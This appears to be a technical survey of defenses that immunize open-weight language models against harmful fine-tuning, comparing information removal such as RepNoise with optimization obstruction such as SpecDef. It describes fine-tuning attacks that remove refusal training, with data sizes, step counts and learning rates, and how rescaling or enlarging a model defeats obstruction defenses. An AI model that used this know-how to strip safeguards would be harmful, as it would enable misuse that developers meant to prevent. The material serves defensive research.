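# Information removal versus optimization obstruction as strategies for immunizing models

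## Harmful fine-tuning and the two ways to resist it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but any user can then train it further. Harmful fine-tuning is further training toward behaviour or knowledge that the developer wanted to withhold. Immunization is a change the developer makes before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or becomes harder. Researchers have tried two broad strategies. Information removal aims to leave nothing in the model that an attacker could use to rebuild the harmful capability. Optimization obstruction leaves the capability recoverable but makes the training that would recover it slow, unstable or misdirected.

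### How training changes a model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters: billions of numbers that scale and combine the signals passing through the network. Training adjusts these numbers. The loss is a single figure for how badly the model predicts a set of example texts, so a low loss on a set of dangerous instructions means that the model gives high probability to writing them out. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, then repeats:

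θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of all weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. If the learning rate is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, the updates overshoot and the loss climbs, which is called divergence. The largest learning rate that avoids divergence depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and some immunization methods work by changing this curvature. The optimizer is the version of the update rule being used, and popular optimizers add refinements such as a running average of past gradients.

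Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from already trained weights and uses far fewer examples. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for both updates to every weight and techniques that need less compute, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a sense of scale, the attacks in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They went through the whole set three times at eight pairs per step, for a total of 3,375 steps.

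### Why refusals come off easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, during pretraining on trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much shorter. It changes how the model answers, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the hazardous knowledge.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model that complied with 0.7% of their harmful test requests. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 ordinary instruction-following or coding examples, it complied with 34 to 59%, depending on the dataset and the run. The same amount of training on maths word problems or medical exam questions left refusals almost untouched. Before any fine-tuning, the team had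 also fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They froze this classifier and applied it to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. At the end of the request it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every one, including versions that complied with most harmful requests. The distinction had survived, then, and the refusal had not. (The classifier measures whether a request looks harmful, which is a different thing from the knowledge needed to fulfil it.)

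Deliberate attacks also take little data or money. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) collects early cases. One group needed only 100 question-and-answer pairs for its attack, and others spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rates of Llama 2 models to nearly zero. In February 2024, a search for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 267 language models.

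More refusal training does not seem to help. As one of the baselines in *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse another 10,000 unsafe questions, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples at a low learning rate. Its score on a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.05 to 0.75, compared with only 0.47 after the same attack on the model without the extra training.

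### What the attacker controls

Most immunization research assumes a threat model (a description of what an attacker can do and wants to do) in which the defender acts once, before release. The attacker then has a complete copy of the weights and chooses the training data, learning rate, optimizer and number of steps. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot screen the data or watch the training, as a company that offers fine-tuning only as a service can.

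Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker picks a training budget after seeing the released weights, so a defender cannot succeed by preparing for a longer attack than the last one. They ran their 3,375-step attack against six published defenses on four models at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although the size of the increase varied considerably and one defense kept harmfulness low on one model.

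The attacker also wants the model to remain useful, so some defenses try to ensure that a model that loses its refusals also loses its fluency.

Threat models usually exclude attackers who can afford to train a capable model from scratch and those who would distill the released model, meaning that they train a new model on its outputs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes both. It then distinguishes accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from misuse by motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A method can be useful against accidental misuse but offer very little protection against motivated attackers.

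### Steps, data, compute and skill

Attacks use several resources, and a defense that makes an attack require more of one may leave it needing little of the others, so it helps to consider each separately. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that evaluators measure tampering in tokens, steps, compute or effort, which makes results hard to compare.

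Attacker steps are the parameter updates that an attacker makes. Most papers report resistance in attacker steps or training examples. Independent tests find less resistance than developers do. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while Casper and colleagues put the best independently tested result at several hundred steps.

Data means distinct harmful examples, so training on the same examples again adds steps but no data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its method, PATCHER, keeps its lead over rival defenses as the attacker takes more steps on a dataset of fixed size. This does not settle what happens when the attacker collects more examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether good harmful data is hard enough to obtain to be a real obstacle.

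Compute is the total processing that the attack requires, which depends on the model size, the batch size and the number of steps. The amount is often trivial. The same authors estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, a defense that holds for a few thousand steps will mostly stop people who lack something other than compute.

An attacker often needs skill, meaning knowledge of how to set up the attack. The learning rate alone can decide whether the attack succeeds. Rosati and colleagues attacked a model protected by TAR, a method that trains against simulated attackers, and tried to restore its score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model still scored 31% after 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. An attacker who tried only the first setting would have concluded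 that the defense worked. More expert attackers have other options, such as restructuring the network before training begins. A step count does not include this preparation, so it has to be measured separately.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

The usual list of requirements comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which sets four conditions: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

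Resistance is the central one. The defender chooses a harmfulness measure h, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, and a threshold φ above which the model counts as harmful. The strength of the defense is then the smallest number of steps that carries the model over the threshold:

t_min = min { t : h(θₜ) > φ }

The defender looks for starting weights θ₀ that make t_min as large as possible. Since attackers differ, the relevant t_min is that of the fastest attack the threat model allows. The formula measures only harmfulness, so a model that collapses into gibberish needs separate treatment. Later work generally counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps its general abilities.

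The 2024 paper distinguishes resistance to any budget from resistance to a limited one. Under strong resistance, h(θₜ) stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker takes, so t_min is effectively infinite. Weak resistance requires only that t_min exceed the attacker's compute budget. (The formula for strong resistance ranges over steps t in a set T, but the paper has already used T for the attacker's compute budget, so only the accompanying text makes the budget unlimited.) The paper suggests that cryptographic schemes that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights might provide strong resistance. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defense can at best make the work sufficiently onerous, which is weak resistance.

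The other three conditions rule out easy but inadequate ways of meeting the first. Stability requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks; without it, a developer could "immunize" a model by ruining it. Generalization requires the defense to hold against harmful examples that the defender never used. In the easier version, these come from the same domain as the defender's examples. In the harder version, they come from a different domain, as when a defense built on toxic text faces an attack with harmful questions and answers. Trainability requires that harmless fine-tuning still reach similar performance in a similar number of steps. The paper treats this last condition as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but argues for including it because people with no bad intentions will look for ways to undo a defense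 that blocks ordinary customization.

### Removing the capability or obstructing the training

The four conditions describe what a defense should achieve but not how to achieve it. The simplest form of information removal is to filter the data before training. If a developer deletes every document about making pathogens more dangerous from the training corpus, the model is never trained on the protocols, and an attacker has to find them and add them through fine-tuning. When a model has already learned the material, removal means trying to erase it. Representation noising, for example, trains the model until its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

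SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues introduce in their paper on convergence rates, is a clear example of obstruction. It multiplies selected components of a few weight matrices by a very large factor and adds layers that cancel the multiplication. The model's outputs stay the same up to rounding, and benchmark scores moved by about one point at most even at a factor of one billion. The change removes none of the model's knowledge, but it makes the loss curve so sharply that ordinary fine-tuning diverges. At a factor of 10,000, attempts to retrain hazardous biology knowledge into a Llama model broke it within about 13 steps at every learning rate tested.

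An attacker needs different resources to defeat each strategy. If removal succeeds, the attacker should be limited mainly by data, because they have to supply the missing facts. Overcoming obstruction takes training steps, compute and skill, and an attacker who discovers how the obstruction works may need no new facts.

In a standard attack, however, both show up as a larger t_min, so the cause cannot be identified from the step count alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology and one on unfiltered data. In a plain attack, the unfiltered model took a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the filtered model took 150. The researchers then rescaled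 two sets of weights in the unfiltered model, shrinking one and enlarging the other by the same factor. This did not change its outputs, because the model uses only the product of the two. The attack now took 225 steps, longer than on the original filtered model, although the unfiltered model had lost no information. Rescaling the filtered model reduced its median to 125. These are medians over three runs with a limit of 293 steps, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the reversal is enough to show that a larger t_min need not mean missing information.

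*DETER* (2026) studied models whose developers suppressed a target subject, medicine, throughout initial training. These models were substantially harder to teach medicine than models whose developers had only filtered it out of the training data. Filtering already withholds the material, so its absence can hardly explain the extra difficulty. Something about how the suppressed models respond to training must contribute.

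Information removal includes filtering of training data and most unlearning methods, among them representation noising. Optimization obstruction includes methods that distort the curvature of the loss, flatten its gradients, train against simulated attackers, or tie harmful learning to a collapse of general ability. This classification is based on what each method is meant to do, and the literature does not always divide the methods the same way. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) groups representation noising with CTRAP, a method designed to make the model collapse under attack, and describes the group as erasing or hindering harmful knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues separate the two, placing representation noising and part of one other method in a category for removing harmful information. Their 72 attack runs did not include any defense from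 that category.

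## What it means to remove information, and what unlimited training can recover

The number of training steps a model needs to relearn a fact cannot show whether the fact was removed, so removal needs a definition that does not depend on training speed. Most researchers use a definition from information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

### Mutual information

The entropy of an unknown quantity Y, written H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain someone is about it. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a quantity with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits. A birthday that could fall on any of 365 days therefore has about 8.5 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

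I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent, and then no method can predict Y better with X than without it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies this to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer completely if and only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the founding had happened in 1949 and the training documents had reflected that, the weights after complete removal would not be predictably different, though they would still vary with the randomness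 of training.

The counterfactual is needed because a released model is one fixed list of numbers, and mutual information exists only between quantities that could have turned out differently. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, acknowledge this problem but still speak of information in the weights. The phrase makes sense only if we imagine many training runs, each with a different answer in the documents. A researcher could actually carry out these runs with invented birthdays, but for established facts of biology they remain a thought experiment.

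### Usable information

Mutual information takes no account of effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing. Their alternative first fixes a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error that any method in V achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Usable information is the difference:

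I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. When V is restricted, however, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is not a contradiction, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

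Someone who can only type prompts has a small V and may get nothing from a model that refuses, while someone who can fine-tune has a much larger V. Optimization obstruction is meant to shrink that V again by making fine-tuning fail. Information removal is meant to leave nothing that could be recovered with any V.

A one-parameter model from Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on information content, shows how far apart the two measures can be. The model's prediction is simply its parameter, which starts at 0. It trains once on a secret label, either +1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples with the label 0. Each harmless update multiplies the parameter by 1 − η. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 100 harmless examples, the parameter ends at about ±0.0000027. The prediction is practically zero and the secret looks lost, but the sign of the parameter still reveals it exactly. (Rounding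 the parameter to five decimal places would destroy it, so the result depends on exact arithmetic.)

### Information in activations and information in weights

Activations are the numbers a model computes from its weights while processing an input. A model's outputs, activations and weights can hold different amounts of information about a secret. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that unlearning methods often suppress an answer in the last stage of the network while earlier hidden activations still encode it. Similarly, the weights can hold information that is absent from the activations.

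Rosati and colleagues' paper on representation noising defines information removal in terms of a model's activations, and explicitly not its weights. They write X for the input text, Z for the activations and Y for the output text, and consider the information removed when I(Z; Y) = 0. Their main theorem identifies I(X; Z), the information that the activations carry about the input, as the quantity to minimize.

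However, I(X; Z) may be impossible to reduce. If a network is injective, meaning it never produces the same activations for two different inputs, then X can in principle be worked out from Z, so H(X | Z) = 0 and I(X; Z) = H(X). H(X) is the entropy of the collection of texts, which doesn't depend on the network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* for deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions. For discrete inputs, the mutual information is the same constant for all but a vanishingly small set of weights. Earlier studies had reported that it fell during training, but they had rounded the activations into bins first. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned figure measures how tightly the network clusters similar inputs.

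Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a corresponding theorem for language models. It covers decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for text generation, under these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy.
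- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw of weights has no chance of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. It then shows that gradient steps cannot map a region with volume into a set with none.

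Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. Their algorithm used the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small to reconstruct 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

The theorem has exceptions. Two tokens with identical embeddings (their input vectors) would collide, and a defender could deliberately make embeddings identical. The proof also assumes the standard training loss, so it does not formally cover a defense that trains on another loss, although the reasoning should extend to similarly smooth losses. Real models use finite-precision numbers, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats when extending the result from activations to output probabilities. Distinct activations can also be very close together. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*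 (2025) found no exact collisions either, but its measure of separation shrank considerably with longer prompts and coarse rounding of the weights.

I(X; Z) is a poor target mainly because, by the theorem, injectivity already holds for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has the same I(X; Z) as a model with extensive knowledge of hazardous biology, so measuring I(X; Z) cannot distinguish the two. Activations that identify the question need not contain the answer. I(Z; Y) has the same defect if Y is a reference answer, because an injective Z carries exactly as much information about Y as the question does.

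Representation noising may still reduce what a limited reader can extract from the activations. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that earlier work on representations concentrated on easily accessible information for this reason.

A low measurement of usable information in a model's activations is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do. Rosati and colleagues taught the very small language model BERT-Tiny a classification task, then scrubbed the task from it until accuracy fell from 92% to about 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured with a simple classifier on the last layer, usable information fell from 0.457 nats to 0.115 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), below the 0.140 in a randomly initialized network. Yet in one run the scrubbed model recovered the task in 280 steps, or in 25 after Rosati and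 colleagues rescaled its weights without changing its outputs, while the random network had not learned the task after 1,000. Leftover information need not explain that gap, because the random network also lacked general language features, and a pretrained model that had never learned the task needed only about 75 steps.

### Why more steps cannot supply a missing fact

If an attacker can train for unlimited steps, what matters is the information in the weights. Let S be a secret, such as a set of birthdays. Let θ₀ be the released weights, D the attacker's data, and R the attacker's random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are independent of everything else. The argument has four steps.

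1. Each update computes new weights from the current weights, some of the data and some of the randomness. After t updates, the weights are therefore θₜ = Fₜ(θ₀, D, R), where the function Fₜ depends on the attacker's method but not on S.
2. By the data processing inequality, I(S; θₜ) ≤ I(S; θ₀, D, R).
3. Independent randomness reveals nothing about S, so the right-hand side equals I(S; θ₀, D).
4. If the released weights and the data together carry no information about S, this is zero. The trained weights then carry none either, whether t is ten or ten billion.

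This argument holds for any learning rate or optimizer, and even if the attacker doesn't use gradient descent. Golatkar and colleagues prove a version for any "readout function", meaning anything an attacker might compute from the scrubbed weights, such as the answer to a question after fine-tuning. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) notes that when removal is incomplete, the mutual information remaining in the weights is an upper bound on what an attacker can extract from them. If ten bits remain, the attacker can extract at most ten bits from the weights, regardless of how much compute they use.

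The word "together" in step 4 matters because the guarantee fails if the attacker's data contains a key to something in the weights. Suppose a developer shifts each birthday by a separate random number of days, stores only the shifted dates in the model and keeps a list of the shifts. Neither the shifted dates nor the list alone reveals anything about the birthdays, but anyone with both can recover every birthday.

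It is easy to erase all the information in a model, but hard to erase S and keep the rest. Golatkar and colleagues point out that adding enough random noise to the weights erases everything, which also makes the model useless.

Optimization obstruction has no comparable guarantee. A reversible change to the weights, such as SpecDef's rescaling, leaves I(S; θ₀) unchanged, so the bound in step 2 is as high as for an unprotected model. A high bound does not mean every attack succeeds. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with two parameters whose output is a × b × X. If it starts at a = b = 0, every gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves, however many steps it takes. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 1, one step is enough to learn the task. But an attacker stuck at the first point can nudge the parameters and start again. So obstruction may permanently block one training procedure without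 stopping an attacker who can choose another. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of these defenses by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly.

### An illustration with 100 birthdays

In a hypothetical example, a model has memorized the birthdays of 100 invented people, each drawn at random from 365 days, for a total of about 851 bits of information. A defender modifies the model so that it no longer answers questions about any of the birthdays. The attacker knows 50 of them, fine-tunes the model on those, and then asks it for the other 50.

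If removal was complete, fine-tuning can teach the model to reply with a date instead of refusing, but it cannot make the date right. Each answer is correct with probability 1/365, so the expected number of correct answers is 50/365, or about 0.14. There is roughly one chance in eight that the model gets any right at all. These figures are the same after 100 steps and after 100 million. (An attacker who saved thousands of versions and kept the one with the best score would do better, but only by checking against the true answers, which brings new information in.)

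If the defender only obstructed training, the weights still hold all of the roughly 425 bits about the 50 untested people. Once the attacker finds a procedure that works, they may recover all 50 answers.

Incomplete removal is harder to judge from a score, because the same amount of leftover information can look like almost perfect removal or an obvious leak. Suppose 50 bits survive. If they are one bit about each of 50 people, such as which half of the year their birthday falls in, the attacker would expect to guess about 0.27 birthdays correctly, compared with about six if the bits are the complete birthdays of nearly six people. Deeb and Roger built a test on the same principle, with invented years of birth as one of its datasets.

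### Facts that the attacker can find or infer

Random birthdays suit the argument unusually well because nobody can look them up or work them out, as people can with much hazardous knowledge. An attacker who fine-tunes on textbooks and published papers has data that is not independent of S, so the bound I(S; θ₀, D) is large even if the weights contain no information about S. Complete removal then only forces the attacker to collect the material.

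Removing information also does not guarantee that the model will learn the material slowly. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, the input is +1 or −1, the correct label equals the input, and the model multiplies the input by a parameter a. At release a = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about the label. Any labelled example from the attacker supplies the rule, and the model is already set up to use it. A single gradient step on that example, with a learning rate of 1, sets a to 1 and makes every prediction correct.

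Facts can also follow from knowledge that the defender wants to keep. Golatkar and colleagues note that anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes. They therefore count only what someone could learn from the weights but could not infer from the retained data. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Models can also make less obvious inferences. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), they pieced together facts from evidence scattered across their training documents. One identified an unnamed city as Paris, and models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

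The right standard for complete removal is often a model that never trained on the material, rather than a score of zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested such a model on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. A considerable share of its answers still contained the knowledge left out of its training, probably because the examples it did train on resembled the excluded ones.

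More training can also help the attacker when the removed facts can be inferred from the knowledge the model retains. That knowledge already has mutual information with S, and further computation may make this information usable, much as decryption does. The guarantee about unlimited steps applies only to the part of S that neither the retained knowledge nor the attacker's data determines.

### Facts and dispositions

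A disposition is a general tendency in a model's responses, such as complying with requests instead of refusing them. Removing a disposition differs from removing a fact because the attacker already knows what compliance looks like and can write examples of it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how little information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They looked for the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score. The program could contain a compressed prompt, training examples or added weights. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), Olmo3-32B, an open model, reached 72% on school maths problems, while the unadapted models they tested scored between 3 and 30%. The best instruction-following scores took larger programs, up to about 1.25 megabytes. These are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. The tasks were harmless, but the results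 are consistent with the attack in which 100 question-and-answer pairs undid refusal training.

The two cases differ because an attacker can write down the 4,358 bits without knowing any secret. Size alone doesn't distinguish them, since 4,358 bits could also store about 500 birthdays. A few examples of compliance also make the model more willing to answer every question, whereas each missing birthday requires its own 8.5 bits. The data-processing argument therefore does not rule out recovering a disposition, because the attacker's data always contains it.

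An unlearning method that only stops a model from answering leaves the facts in the model. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of steps. We would expect this if the facts were still there, but the speed alone doesn't prove it.

Many dangerous capabilities are skills, such as planning an experiment, rather than isolated facts or simple dispositions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a measure that would cover skills as well. They define the information a model holds about a task as the length of the shortest program that performs the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that performs it with the model. If this difference is small for a dangerous task, releasing the weights does not make the task much easier. Obstruction would do little to reduce the difference,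 since a script that reverses a known rescaling is short. However, neither length is computable, and the length without the model is hard even to estimate, so nobody can yet measure the difference directly.

### Training from scratch

Threat models usually exclude attackers who can train a capable model from scratch. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) points out that protecting the released model matters less against someone who could train or heavily repurpose another one. The data-processing argument still holds, but the attacker's training corpus now supplies the information. If no text records the 100 birthdays, no amount of compute will recover them. If the missing knowledge is in the scientific literature, an attacker with unlimited resources can eventually train it into some model, so even complete removal from the released model can only delay them.

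## Erasing harmful content from internal representations

Most removal methods work on activations because nobody has a practical way to edit billions of weights until they hold nothing about a harmful capability. These methods train the model until the activations it computes on harmful text are of little use for writing more of it. Rosati and colleagues introduced representation noising (RepNoise) in 2024, applying this idea to defend against harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise targets the harmful representations themselves, whereas earlier studies had suggested that ordinary safety training leaves them in place and teaches the model to bypass them. An attacker would then only have to undo the bypass.

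### The three-part loss

The defender needs pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one safe. Rosati and colleagues took 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, and had Llama-2-7b-chat write the safe answers, which were mostly refusals or explanations of why an answer would be harmful. They then trained the model to minimize

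L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

where α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves fluency and also gives the model more practice at refusing.
- ℓ_ascent is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training pushes this loss up, which is called gradient ascent. RepNoise does this at every layer, by feeding each layer's activations directly into the language-model head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into token probabilities. The loss can grow large enough to swamp the other terms, so the implementation uses its logarithm.
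- ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random draws from a Gaussian distribution, again at every layer.

The last two terms exclude the question's tokens, which both answers share. The model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

In the theory, ℓ_noise is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I)), which measures how much the distribution of activations Z for a given input X differs from standard Gaussian noise. Computing it requires the probability distribution of the activations, and the defender has only samples. The implementation therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. Let k be a kernel, a function that gives a high value to two vectors that lie close together. With z and z′ drawn from the harmful activations and n and n′ from the noise,

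MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2 E[k(z, n)]

With a Gaussian kernel this is zero only when the two distributions match, and gradient descent can reduce it.

However, the substitution weakens the information-theoretic argument. If the KL term were zero, every input would produce the same distribution of activations, so the activations would reveal nothing about the input. MMD compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise. A network could make MMD small by giving each harmful text its own fixed vector, as long as the vectors looked Gaussian as a group, and each vector would still identify its text. The MMD term can therefore scramble the activations so that simple methods can't extract the information, even though it is still there.

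### Why raising the loss was not enough

Rosati and colleagues tested a simpler defense as a baseline. This defense, called adversarial loss, drops the noise term and uses only the stability and ascent terms to make harmful answers unlikely. They scored each attacked model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 using a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. After a light attack, with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the baseline scored 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. With 10,000 examples, the baseline scored 0.70, nearly the same as the undefended model's 0.74.

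The researchers judged the adversarial-loss defense superficial after applying the language-model head to each layer in turn and tracking the probability of 100 harmful answers. With adversarial loss, the probability dropped mostly toward the last layer, which suggests that the earlier layers were still computing the harmful answer. With RepNoise, it dropped fairly evenly across the layers. The we
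ights showed a similar pattern, with the adversarial-loss model's largest differences in the later layers, though the researchers say they cannot be certain what such differences mean.

Ablations of RepNoise that removed one component at a time complicate this account. Without its noise term, RepNoise still held the score to 0.08 in the light attack, but it failed in the heaviest attack, which used 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, scoring 0.71. Without the ascent term, it scored 0.77 even in the light attack, much worse than having no defense. With ascent only at the output instead of at every layer, it scored 0.44. So raising the loss seems superficial mainly when it happens only at the output. Ascent at every layer provides much of the protection, and the noise term matters most against longer attacks.

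### A derivation from training dynamics

Although RepNoise aims to remove information, its mathematical justification concerns how training moves through the space of possible weights. Rosati and colleagues start from a formula by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto for the probability that training on a new task takes a model from one set of weights to another in a given time. In simplified form, it is

p(θ\*, t\* | θ₀, 0) ≈ exp(−[L(θ\*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θₜ) dt) dθ

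Here L is the loss on harmful data, θ₀ the released weights, θ\* weights that minimize the harmful loss, and t\* the number of attacker steps. The first factor, the static potential, depends on the difference in loss between θ₀ and θ\*. The second, reachability, sums over the possible training paths and gives less weight to those with large gradients. The defender controls only θ₀, and so looks for a value that makes the whole expression small.

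The argument then links this probability to information:

1. By a theorem from earlier work on restricting what a model can learn, a higher loss on harmful answers Y means lower mutual information I(Z; Y) between activations and answers.
2. A higher starting loss puts the model further from the harmful weights and, the argument assumes, makes the gradients along the way larger. Both are supposed to lower the probability of arriving.
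3. By the data processing inequality, the information that passes from input to output cannot exceed I(X; Z), the information that the activations carry about the input.
4. Minimizing I(X; Z) should therefore reduce I(Z; Y), raise the loss and minimize the probability of reaching θ\*.

Several links in the argument are weak. The simplification drops the randomness of training and a term for how the gradients spread out or converge, which the researchers acknowledge could play a major role. Optimizing that term would require the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. A high loss also does not guarantee large gradients. For example, the two-parameter model stuck at a = b = 0 can have a high loss and no gradient at all. The first factor, as written, works against the argument because its exponent equals L(θ₀) − L(θ\*), so a higher starting loss increases the factor and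 therefore the probability. I(X; Z) is also a poor target because an ordinary network keeps its inputs distinguishable.

In slides presenting the work, Rosati and colleagues say that RepNoise does not optimally minimize the transition probability and needs empirical validation. Even a flawless derivation would show only that an attacker is unlikely to reach harmful weights by step t\*, and the attacker might still reach them later. The RepNoise paper's definition of success is consistent with this limit, since it requires only weak resistance. By 2026, Rosati and colleagues were saying that existing training-resistance methods lacked theoretical grounding.

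### The original experiments

The main experiments attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with BeaverTails questions and harmful answers, going through the data once, then scored the model's answers to questions it had not seen in training. One pass through 10,000 examples is about 1,250 attacker steps at the stated batch size of eight. (An appendix gives a batch size of four for the same attack, which would make it 2,500.)

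| Harmfulness score | Before attack | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

No other defense in the comparison resisted all the attacks. A second set of attacks used 351 examples to train the model to continue toxic text. The undefended model's toxicity scores reached 0.74, while the defended model's stayed at or below 0.07.

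In these tests the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues describe as the best case. To check generalization, they withheld five categories of harm from the defense, including crime, violence and privacy, and attacked with 1,000 examples from each. Across three learning rates the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without the defense. The defense also held when they trained it on 5,000 randomly chosen examples and attacked with 5,000 others. This is good evidence that RepNoise does more than block particular sentences. But all the examples came from one dataset, BeaverTails, so they shared a style.

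The defended model could still learn harmless tasks. The team fine-tuned both models on five tasks that require turning text, such as a restaurant description, into structured data. On a video-game task, the score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.19 to 0.83 for the undefended model and from 0.20 to 0.83 for the defended one. Final scores on the other four tasks differed by at most 0.01. Training on one of the tasks may have weakened the defense, because a light harmful attack afterward reached a harmfulness score of 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

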